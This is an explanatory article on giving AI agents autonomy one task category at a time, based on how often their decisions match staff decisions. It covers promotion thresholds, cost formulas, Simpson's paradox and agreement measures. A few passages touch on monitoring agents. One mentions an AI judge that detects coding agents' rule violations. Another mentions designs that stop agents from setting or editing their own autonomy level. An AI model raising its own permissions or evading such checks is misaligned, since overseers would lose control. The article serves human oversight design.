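# Granting AI Agents Autonomy One Task Category at a Time, Based on Agreement with Humans

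## What it means to grant autonomy by task category

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to act in some environment, for example by changing a record, sending a message or issuing a payment, rather than only to produce text. Any organisation that uses one has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which a person must approve first. Some organisations decide this separately for each kind of work. They compare the agent's decisions with those of their staff and let the agent act alone on the kinds of work where the two have matched often enough. People continue to approve everything else. Utah's pilots with AI systems that renew prescriptions follow a version of this approach.

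Suppose a company has an AI agent that receives 10,000 customer service requests a month. The company sorts the requests into five task categories, which are defined kinds of work, such as small refunds, and it grants or withholds autonomy for a whole category at a time. For each category, the company has calculated an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the agent's decision matches the human's.

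| Task category | Requests a month | Agreement rate | Present mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 6,000 | 99% | Autonomous |
| Order queries | 2,500 | 98% | Approval |
| Small refunds | 1,000 | 95% | Approval |
| Large refunds | 400 | 80% | Shadow |
| Account closures | 100 | 60% | Shadow |

The agent works in three modes at once, depending on the type of request. Address changes are in autonomous mode, so when a customer sends a new address, the agent updates the record without anyone's approval, and staff check samples or exceptions afterwards. Small refunds, such as $15 for a broken mug, are in approval mode. The agent proposes a refund, and an employee accepts, changes or rejects it before any money moves. Account closures are in shadow mode. An employee handles the whole request without seeing the agent's decision, which is only logged so that the company can later compare it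 with the employee's.

Moving a category to a mode with less human review is a promotion, and moving it back to one with more is a demotion. The company can promote or demote one category without changing the other four. If the agent began to mishandle addresses after a change to the customer database, for example, the company could return address changes to approval mode and keep refunds in their current mode. This requires changing only the software around the agent, which looks up the category of each request and then lets the agent's action through, holds it for an employee, or only records it.

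### The cost of a single setting

The simplest alternative is one setting for the whole agent. If the company put everything in approval mode and each approval took two minutes, staff would spend about 333 hours a month on approvals. Address changes would take 200 of those hours. At 99% agreement, reviewers would find about 60 address changes they would have decided differently, or one every 3 hours and 20 minutes. In the same 3 hours and 20 minutes, they could review all hundred account closures and find about 40 disagreements.

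Letting the agent act alone on everything would save all that time, but it would then settle about 80 large refunds and 40 account closures a month differently from staff, even with an overall agreement rate of 97.2%. The agent may be right in some of those cases, because the agreement rate measures only whether the decisions match. But mistakes in these two categories are likely to do the most harm, and a single permissive setting would remove human review from them too.

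### From levels of automation to entrusted activities

Engineers were grading the independence of machines long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts entirely on its own. At the fifth level, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, much as in approval mode. At the seventh, it does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Operators could also trade control with the computer, handing over certain tasks completely and taking them back when necessary. With one experimental manipulator of the period, an operator could leave the arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, or take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

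A single scale is awkward for a system that does several things, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets the level differ across four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate one heavily and another hardly at all. For a small refund in approval mode, the agent looks up the order and checks it against the refund policy without help, but it can only propose a decision, and it pays nothing out until a person agrees. These functions are stages in handling a request, so small refunds and account closures both pass through all four. A company that wants to treat the two differently needs to set levels by type of work as well.

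Medical education had use for such a division, because a trainee doctor may be ready for one procedure and not for another. Olle ten Cate, a researcher at University Medical Center Utrecht, introduced the entrustable professional activity in 2005. It is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over fully once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. It can be as small as measuring and reporting blood pressure or as large as managing a clinical ward. Ten Cate, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)*, contrast these activities with competencies. A competency, such as skill in communication, describes a person, whereas an activity describes work that someone has to do. The assessor's task is to decide how much supervision this trainee needs for this activity, on five levels:

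1. The trainee has no permission to act.
2. The trainee may act with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee may act with a supervisor who is elsewhere but quickly available.
4. The trainee may act unsupervised, with only distant oversight.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior trainees.

All five levels describe what the trainee may do, whereas an ordinary grade describes how well the trainee did. Each level applies to a particular activity, so one person can hold several levels at once. In a lecture in Geneva, ten Cate (2019) showed a single trainee's portfolio with different activities at different levels. Similarly, the customer-service agent can have different levels of autonomy for different task categories. Shadow mode roughly corresponds to level 1, approval mode to level 2, and autonomous mode with later checks to about levels 3 and 4.

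The comparison with trainees does not hold everywhere. Part of the case for giving trainees early independence is that they need the practice, and ten Cate and colleagues argue that graduates who have never carried responsibility may endanger their patients. The company has no such reason to let its agent close accounts alone. Supervisors also judge trainees on more than results. *Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) lists ability, integrity, reliability and humility as the conditions for trust, and recommends that high-stakes decisions draw on several sources, such as short observations, tests of knowledge and feedback from different people. An agreement rate would be one such source. It is evidence of ability and, to some extent, reliability, but an agent could match staff on 95% of small refunds and still go ahead with an unusual request that it should have passed to a person.

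Ten Cate also separates ad hoc from summative entrustment. An ad hoc decision lets a trainee do something on a particular occasion, and a summative decision gives standing permission. An employee who approves one refund is making an ad hoc decision. Promoting small refunds to autonomous mode is a summative decision. It requires much more evidence because it covers a thousand requests a month that nobody has seen yet.

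### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are based on the user's role, and it illustrates them with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can edit or take over the agent's part. A consultant gives preferences and expert advice while the agent plans and does most of the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

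All five versions use the same model, tools and computer. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a very capable agent can consult its user before every step and a less capable one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

Overall, the customer-service agent is closest to the approver level, because Feng and colleagues allow the approver to specify in advance which actions need approval, and the company has done this by category. The company keeps more control over address changes than an observer would have, since staff can correct a record or demote the category without shutting the agent off. Feng and colleagues also raise the problem of rubber stamping, in which approvers lose interest and approve everything. This is another reason to be careful about sending staff 6,000 address changes a month that are nearly always fine.

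A company cannot determine from the five roles alone when small refunds should leave approval mode. It also needs a formal promotion rule that specifies a measure, a threshold, a number of cases, and what would return the category to approval mode. The closest thing to such a rule in Feng and colleagues' paper is a procedure called assisted evaluation. A tester first runs the agent on benchmark tasks with no user involvement. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the run with approvals and rejections, then with consultation, and so on until the agent reaches the rate. The least user involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level.

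The paper also proposes autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or environment. Because the certificate covers the whole agent, it could not permit autonomous address changes while holding account closures to a lower level. A tester could run an assisted evaluation on small refunds alone, but the result would describe performance on a benchmark at one time. The procedure does not use the evidence that builds up as the agent and the staff decide real cases.

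### Capability and permission

Granting an agent autonomy for a task category means permitting it to do those tasks without external guidance. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead uses "autonomy" for an agent's capacity to operate without such guidance, which a company cannot grant by changing a setting. The field's vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Assisted evaluation is in slight tension with the view that autonomy is a design choice, because the least help an agent needs to succeed depends largely on its capability.

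In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil turn the difference between capability and permission into a review procedure. They start from the case of an employee who is fully able to do a task alone but must still ask first. They rate each AI system on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the organisation allows. The allowed level cannot exceed the capability level. Reviewers consider how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions and who would answer for them, then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, where the agent only carries out limited tasks on request, the application needs a redesign.

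One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can break that general goal into steps and carry them out, which puts it at the fourth level of capability. The company runs it at the third level of allowed autonomy, with a person approving consequential steps, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt data that other systems use. Another system supports engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can act under supervision, but the company lets it only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well, and there is no independent record for checking the system's answers.

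Zheng and colleagues conclude from the two deployments that their framework manages risk effectively. They give no error rates or incident counts for either system, so the cases are better evidence of how one large company reasons about permission than of how well that reasoning works.

The same reasoning applies to the customer-service agent. If the agreement rate for account closures rose from 60% to 99%, the company would have good evidence that the agent could decide closures much as staff do. It might still keep closures in approval mode, because a customer whose account the agent closes by mistake may never come back. Conversely, a much simpler program that can only update addresses might safely do so on its own.

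Permission can also change while capability stays the same. Zheng and colleagues expect that individual workflows in the advisory system may advance to supervised action as the automatic checks on them mature. They also allow the data-repair system to drop back to giving advice if operating conditions change. Neither move would require a new assessment of capability. This closely resembles promotion and demotion by task category, but workflows move up as the organisation's confidence grows, and the framework doesn't quantify that confidence.

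## Writing the promotion rule

A promotion rule turns confidence in an agent into conditions that a company writes down before it looks at the agent's results. For small refunds, the customer-service company has six decisions to make:

1. Which requests belong to the category. It might include every refund of up to $50.
2. What counts as a match between the agent's decision and an employee's.
3. The window, which is the run of cases or the period over which the company calculates the agreement rate.
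4. The threshold that the agreement rate must reach in that window.
5. Who authorises the promotion.
6. What triggers a demotion.

The boundary of the category matters as much as the threshold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for adjusting an agent's permissions as evidence about it accumulates. Its promotion conditions apply to any change that lets through even one consequential request that the old settings would have stopped. Raising the limit for small refunds from $50 to $100 would therefore be a promotion. The company would need evidence about refunds between $50 and $100, which a good record on smaller ones doesn't provide.

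### What counts as a match

In approval mode, the natural definition of a match is a proposal the employee accepts unchanged. Suppose staff review 1,000 small refunds, accept 950 as proposed, correct the amount in 30 and reject 20. They have approved 98%, with or without corrections, but the agreement rate is 95% and the correction rate is 5%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on running AI agents that write software, separates these rates because approval alone can hide a consistent fault. If a reviewer approves every database query but has to fix its date range each time, the approval rate is 100%, yet an agent working alone would repeat the mistake in every query.

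Jarmak also counts rejected and expired proposals among the cases. If the company left out its 20 rejections, the agreement rate for small refunds would rise to 96.9% even though the agent had not improved.

An employee who rewords the agent's message to a customer has changed the proposal, but the customer gets the same money. The company could reasonably count only changes to the decision, the amount or the recipient as disagreements, as long as it settles that list before it calculates any rates. In shadow mode there is no proposal to accept, so the company compares two independent decisions and must also set in advance how close two amounts have to be to match, such as whether $14.50 matches $15.

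All the cases in a window should come from the same version of the agent. An agreement record applies only to the model and prompts that produced it, so a change to either means reassessing whether the agent qualifies for autonomy. The number of cases the window needs depends on the threshold.

### Thresholds in existing rules

Most published thresholds are round numbers with little evidence to support them. Jarmak traces a proposed cutoff of 95% unmodified approvals to a practitioner's article that reports no measurement supporting it. *The Autonomy Dial*, a software blog post on tianpan.co, suggests that an agent can move beyond suggestions when people accept more than 90% of them unchanged, and can act without confirmation when people confirm more than 95% of its actions unchanged. It offers no data for either figure. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI,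 requires three, five and then eight review cycles for successive promotions, and describes such numbers as estimates that still need calibration. Utah's prescription pilots use 98% and 99%.

The blog post adds that if the 5% of actions that people correct include the most harmful ones, the confirmation step is worth keeping whatever the agreement rate. That means 95% cannot be the right threshold for every kind of work.

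A company might also require improvement, for example by promoting a category only if its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier. With monthly windows, small refunds would pass if staff corrected 9% of them in January and 5% in April. But address changes would fail if staff corrected none in either month, because a correction rate can't fall below zero, so the rule would never promote a category in which the agent had never needed a correction.

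The same condition is too easy for a poorly performing category to meet. Account closures would pass if their correction rate fell from 60% to 40%, even though staff would still be overruling many of the decisions. A category with a steady correction rate of 1% would pass or fail largely by chance. An upper limit on the correction rate avoids these problems. Comparing the rate with earlier windows is still useful as a warning, since a company should find out why corrections have risen before it promotes anything.

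Some rules combine several measures. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. The system promotes them only if they stay within the limits on every one of five measures for a minimum period:

- the share of incidents they resolve correctly without help
- the time they take to resolve an incident
- the share of their actions that were unnecessary or wrong
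- how often the system has to undo their changes
- how often people override them

Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood kinds of incident without human intervention. They make unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those repairs visibly affected customers. Because the system runs in production, this is better evidence than a proposal. However, Malik does not give the limits or compare the rule with any other. The system also calculates how many devices a repair could affect and reverses failed changes automatically, so these safeguards may explain the good results more than the promotion rule does.

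### Scoring the whole agent

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has published a design that promotes an entire agent at once. In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score determines the agent's tier:

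| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41 to 70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with audits afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To enter a tier, it must score five points above the tier's lower limit for a whole window, and it drops out if its score falls to the limit. For the top tier, those scores are 96 and 91. The gap stops an agent near a boundary from moving up and down every few actions.

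AWS also demotes an agent as soon as its safety score drops below a separate minimum. Without that minimum, an agent with 50 for safety and 100 for everything else would be near the top of the trusted tier, with an overall score of 90. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves that under any weighted average, a system can outscore another while doing worse on the one critical measure. It proposes setting a maximum error rate for each critical kind of mistake and refusing automatic processing if the system exceeds any of them.

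A safety minimum does not solve the same problem across task categories. Fifty typical requests to the customer-service agent would include about 30 address changes, 12 or 13 order queries, five small refunds and two large ones. About 60% of 50-request windows would contain no account closures. The agent could therefore reach the top tier mainly by changing addresses correctly, and would then be allowed to close accounts.

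AWS limits an agent's safety score according to how often humans reject its proposals, so if operators reject 30% of them, the score cannot exceed 70. But if staff rejected every proposal they disagreed with, the limit for the customer-service agent as a whole would be about 97, because most requests are easy. For account closures alone, it would be 60. A company could fix this by calculating a separate score for each category, while keeping much of AWS's design.

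GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends giving an automated workflow more autonomy in stages, with no numerical threshold for advancing. The workflow starts by only writing reports, then shows people the changes it would make. In some cases, it next makes real changes to a safe target outside production. GitHub calls this step shadow evaluation, but it differs from shadow mode because the changes are real. Finally, the workflow acts on the live system.

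For small refunds, shadow evaluation would mean letting the agent issue payments in a test version of the payment system. The company might find that the agent pays twice when a customer sends two messages about the same mug. The agreement rate would not show this error, because the agent and the employee both decided to refund $15. A company could therefore also require a successful test run before promotion.

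GitHub also advises teams to save what the workflow predicted at the time of the decision, rather than reconstruct it later from logs. Teams should also record who or what made each later correction, since an automatic edit is weaker evidence of a mistake than a change by a trusted person. This advice applies to any agreement rate.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

A company that can estimate what reviews and errors cost can choose a better promotion threshold than a round number. Let *e* be the agent's error rate in a category, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of reviewing one case, and *r* the share of errors that reviewers catch.

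Without review, the average case costs *eL*. With review, it costs *c* + (1 − *r*)*eL*, because the company pays for the review and still suffers the errors that reviewers miss. Dropping review is cheaper when

*eL* < *c* + (1 − *r*)*eL*

which simplifies to

*e* < *c* / (*rL*).

Suppose a review costs $2 (two minutes at $60 an hour) and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Dropping review then saves money when the error rate is below 5% if each error costs $50, but only below 0.125% if each costs $2,000, so a single threshold can't suit both kinds of task.

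The table applies the formula to all five categories, using invented error costs. For now, it counts every disagreement between the agent and an employee as an agent error.

| Task category | Cost of an error | Dropping review pays below | Present disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | $100 | 2.5% | 1% |
| Order queries | $20 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Small refunds | $50 | 5% | 5% |
| Large refunds | $500 | 0.5% | 20% |
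| Account closures | $2,000 | 0.125% | 40% |

Reviewing every address change would cost $12,000 a month and prevent 48 errors worth $4,800. Reviewing every account closure would cost $200 and prevent 32 errors worth $64,000. Order queries are well below their limit, so on these figures the company should already have promoted them. Small refunds are exactly at their limit, so the company would gain nothing yet by dropping review.

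Factories have used a version of this calculation for decades. The quality expert W. Edwards Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is below the result, the factory should inspect nothing, and if it is above, the factory should inspect everything. This is the formula above with *r* equal to 1, so it assumes inspectors catch every defect. Michel Baudin's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) calls the logic unimpeachable but points out that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The cost of wrongly closing an account is hard to estimate for the same reason.

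In 1985, the quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases in which companies had saved money by following Deming's criterion. The criterion assumes that the process is continuously monitored and that no batches come from periods when it was out of control. A company that stops reviewing refunds likewise assumes that next month's error rate will resemble last month's. In several of the factories, the process did not improve enough for inspection to stop, and Papadakis concluded that they would have to keep inspecting everything indefinitely. Some task categories may similarly never leave approval mode.

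The all-or-nothing answer depends on the assumption that one error doesn't cause others, but an agent's errors can spread. If an agent records a wrong address, it may later send a replacement there and then refund the customer for a parcel that never arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a similar cost model and finds that reviewing only some actions can cost the least. In that model, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm of an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, and 92% of actions when the harm is 80% of that cost. These percentages depend on an assumed rate of spread, but the result supports checking some cases even in a category where errors cost little.

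The formula also makes autonomy look more attractive when review gets worse. If reviewers became careless and caught only 40% of errors, the limit for a $50 error would double to 10%, even though the company might do better to improve the review. A company should therefore measure *r*, for example with seeded checks, before it uses the formula to justify a promotion.

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* accounts for this with a fixed error rate that remains after review. Review is then worth its cost only if the agent's error rate exceeds that remaining rate plus *c*/*L*. If 1% of reviewed cases were still wrong, the agent's error rate would have to exceed 5% to justify review when an error costs $50, and 1.1% when it costs $2,000. If the agent's error rate were below 1%, review would add more errors than it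 removed, regardless of what an error costs.

A company that uses an AI reviewer has a further reason to get these numbers right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on drafts written by another AI, in 540 separate sessions. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. Nearly every reviewer checked either nothing or everything, and the switch came close to this break-even point. At a stated error rate of 5%, where the expected time was almost the same either way, 54% checked every line. A company that tells such a reviewer the agent is nearly always right should expect it to check almost nothing.

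### Permission based on harm

A rival approach sets permission by what an action could do, regardless of the agent's track record. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. For example, an agent that helps to discharge hospital patients may read a patient's chart on its own and propose discharge instructions to a clinician, but it may never sign the discharge order. The paper aligns these tiers with OpenAI guidance that bases an action's risk on whether it changes data, whether anyone can undo it, what permissions it needs and how much money it involves.

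Other schemes make finer distinctions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating other agents. Drafting an email for a person to send is fully reversible, closing a case is partly reversible, and a message that has reached a customer is hard to take back. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) considers both reversibility and the damage a wrong action would do. Software blocks the dangerous actions, approves the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person.

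The rule needs to consider harm as well as reversibility. A reply to an order query is hard to take back once the customer has read it, but a wrong delivery date usually does little harm. If the rule considered only reversibility, the company would keep paying people to approve 2,500 such replies a month.

The best argument for basing permission only on harm is that an agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight. A thousand correct refunds reveal little about a rare mistake that could ruin a customer, and the company may have no good estimate of *L* for a kind of harm it has never seen. But a rule based only on harm ignores the agent's record. An agent that agreed with staff on 60% of address changes would get the same freedom as one that agreed on 99%. A new agent could also start acting alone on low-risk work before anyone had checked whether it could do the work.

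In practice, people who use agents consider both their experience with the agent and the type of action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI assistants. Some became more willing to grant permission as they gained experience with a particular agent. Yet 69.2% of survey respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files.

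A rule can combine the two approaches by using potential harm to set the most independent mode that a category can ever reach, and the track record to determine how far it has progressed towards that mode. Bara does this with a table. Suppose a task is well defined, its results are easy to check, and the AI has a mature record on it. If errors would have minor consequences, the AI may work alone within set limits. If the consequences would be moderate, people check a sample of its output afterwards, and if they would be severe, people review all of it before use. Only evidence from the particular type of task counts, so a model's general ability does not qualify it for more autonomy.

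*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) combines the two in a similar way for business agents. Each skill has one of four levels, which range from drafting with no effect to acting freely with audits afterwards. A sales agent can assess potential customers at the highest level while its contract negotiations stay at the lowest. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a set amount always need a person, regardless of the agent's record elsewhere. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, also reduce supervision as an agent proves reliable but allow for high-risk actions to keep requiring approval. Their example is a customer-service email agent that they have not tested in production.

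These fixed limits partly duplicate the cost formula, since an irreversible mistake has a large *L* and so a very low permitted error rate. They are most useful where the formula is hard to apply. Jarmak argues that some failures are so rare and serious that an agent could never accumulate enough cases to justify autonomy, even with a perfect record. With only 100 account closures a month, the company would struggle to show that the error rate was below 0.125%.

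The company could instead make the action less harmful. Suppose it kept closed accounts for 30 days and let customers restore them with one click. If that reduced the cost of a mistaken closure from $2,000 to $50, the permitted error rate would rise from 0.125% to 5%. At 60% agreement, the agent would still be far from meeting that limit, but promotion would become possible.

### Authorising promotions and demotions

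The AWS design promotes and demotes agents between tiers automatically. Several other designs require a person to approve promotions but not demotions. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a person authorises each promotion, the agent never sets its own autonomy, and demotions need no authorisation. The design also records how long each authoriser takes, how often they refuse and how often they open the evidence, because someone who approves every promotion without reading the evidence adds no protection. *The Agentic Company OS* stores each skill's level in a version-controlled file that AI agents cannot edit, so every change leaves a record.

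Demotion is usually faster than promotion. Under Bara's rule, a team demotes a type of task immediately after a critical error, after two consecutive cycles above the error limit, or when it no longer has enough people to check the work. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. Malik's system demotes agents for a single category of incident when failures in that category pass a limit, and can return entirely to giving advice if failures rise everywhere. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, automatically withdraws autonomy for a class of tasks when test results or production evidence worsen, for example after a model upgrade.

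The rule is asymmetric because a late promotion wastes review time, whereas a late demotion lets errors through. For account closures, an unnecessary review costs $2 and an error costs $2,000. The difference is much smaller for order queries. A needless demotion there would cost the company $5,000 a month in reviews, so a single wrong delivery date should not trigger one.

The company could now write rules like these for two of its categories:

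| Part of the rule | Small refunds | Account closures |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Refunds of up to $50 | All requests to close an account |
| Next promotion | Approval to autonomous | Shadow to approval |
| Match | Staff leave the decision, amount and recipient unchanged | Agent and employee independently reach the same decision |
| Window | Latest 1,000 cases with the same model and prompts | Latest 300 cases with the same model and prompts |
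| Threshold | 97% | 90% |
| Most independent mode allowed | Autonomous | Approval |
| Who authorises promotion | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
| Demotion | Agreement below 95% in the audit sample, or any payment to the wrong person | Agreement below 85%, or any approved closure of the wrong account |

The threshold for small refunds is 97%, above the break-even rate of 95%, because an agent could reach 95% in one window by luck. The threshold for account closures can be lower, since an employee will still decide every case after promotion. Neither category currently qualifies.

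## Dividing the work into categories

The agent agreed with humans on 9,720 of 10,000 requests, an overall rate of 97.2%. These matches were on 5,940 address changes, 2,450 order queries, 950 small refunds, 320 large refunds and 60 account closures. The agent would pass a single 95% threshold for all its work, including the closures.

Account closures are too rare to affect the overall agreement rate much. If the agent decided all 100 of them differently from staff, the rate would still be 96.6%. Large refunds and account closures together make up 5% of requests but 43% of disagreements. The same problem can arise wherever a rule counts different kinds of cases together. The contract for one of Utah's prescription pilots, for example, counts patients across all drugs.

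### When the mix of requests changes

An overall rate can even rise while the agent gets worse at everything. Suppose that next month more customers than usual move house and fewer ask for refunds:

| Task category | Requests this month | Agreement | Requests next month | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 6,000 | 99% | 8,000 | 98% |
| Order queries | 2,500 | 98% | 1,500 | 97% |
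| Small refunds | 1,000 | 95% | 400 | 94% |
| Large refunds | 400 | 80% | 80 | 75% |
| Account closures | 100 | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| All requests | 10,000 | 97.2% | 10,000 | 97.4% |

The overall rate rises because address changes, the easiest category, grow from 60% to 80% of requests. A company that wants one figure for a monthly report can apply each category's new rate to the old mix of requests. Here that gives about 96%, which correctly shows a decline.

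Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. It also turns up in tests of language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute made it less fair about others. The combined results showed no such harm, but when the researchers separated them by context, they found significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

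*Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) shows that the conclusion can reverse again as an analyst divides the data by further factors. The figure for each of the company's five categories is still an average over different kinds of request, so dividing the categories further could reverse the conclusion again.

### Weak groups inside a category

Medical imaging provides an early and worrying example. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied a model that looked for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The model's overall score for pneumothorax was 0.87. This score is the chance that the model would rank a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

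A radiologist then looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The team labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. About 80% of the cases had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated, rather than on the untreated patients whose lives were at risk.

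Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. They also found it in a much more accurate model, which detects hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones, where a doctor would most want help.

They compared three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list and label the groups in advance, but they will miss any group they don't think of. Experts can instead look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare ones. The third way is to have software cluster similar cases and compare the clusters' error rates. Clustering worked fairly well for collapsed lungs, where drains were visible in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it failed to separate the groups that mattered.

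These image models are old, but agents built on language models can have the same problem. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people played customers of a retail agent. Each participant did four of 18 tasks, such as changing an order or returning a delivery. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The overall difference by dialect remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

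The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The comparison still matters because both groups made the same kinds of request, so a company that sorted its work only by type of request would have averaged the two groups together in every category.

The customer-service company might find a similar split in small refunds. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 go back to the card the customer paid with, and the agent matches staff on 98% of those. The other 100 go to a different card, and the agent matches staff on 68%. The overall rate is still 95%. If the company made these two separate categories, refunds to the original card would pass its 97% threshold. Staff would keep reviewing refunds to a different card, which are also the requests a fraudster is most likely to make.

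However, a company that tries enough ways of dividing its data will find some groups that look weak or strong by luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats the groups found by such a search as unconfirmed candidates. One search in that paper found a group, defined by three properties, with a 95% error rate. The company should therefore check the two refund groups on next month's requests before it promotes either. This matters most for the group that looks strong, because the company is about to stop reviewing its requests.

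### Agreement on each decision

Even a category of very similar cases can have a misleading agreement rate if one decision is much more common than the other. Suppose a security team receives 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, and a perfect analyst escalates those 10 and dismisses the rest. An agent that dismisses everything agrees with the analyst 99% of the time but catches no attacks.

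Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *q* is the agreement expected if both sides answered independently at their usual rates, then

*κ* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The analyst dismisses 99% of alerts and the agent dismisses 100%, so by chance they would both dismiss 99% × 100% = 99% of them and would never both escalate one. Both *p* and *q* are therefore 0.99, and kappa is (0.99 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.

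Kappa shows that this agent is poor, but it can also make a good one look poor. Suppose a second agent catches 90% of attacks and wrongly escalates 1% of harmless alerts. If half of the 1,000 alerts were attacks, its kappa would be 0.89. If only 10 were attacks, its kappa would fall to about 0.62, even though it recognises each kind of alert as well as before. On the scale given in *AdversaBench* (2026), that is a drop from strong to moderate agreement with the analyst.

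Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990, and researchers who compare AI judges with people still run into it. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tested extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), an AI judge looked for rule violations by coding agents. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation but slightly below zero for two types that rarely occurred.

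Some researchers therefore replace kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement along with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which do not drop sharply when one answer dominates. Using these measures in a promotion rule would bring back the original problem, because the agent that dismisses every alert would score 0.98 on PABAK and 0.99 on AC1.

A simpler method is to calculate a separate agreement rate for each type of decision the analyst made. The first agent matches the analyst on all 990 dismissals and none of the 10 escalations. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 50%. The second agent's balanced accuracy is 94.5%, regardless of how many attacks there are. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this average for choosing AI judges when the correct answers are known.

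In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, AI models that read chest X-rays had a balanced accuracy of 0.5 for findings related to collapsed lungs, the score a system gets by always giving the same answer. There were few positive cases, so the figure is uncertain, but experienced intensive-care doctors did far better on the same images.

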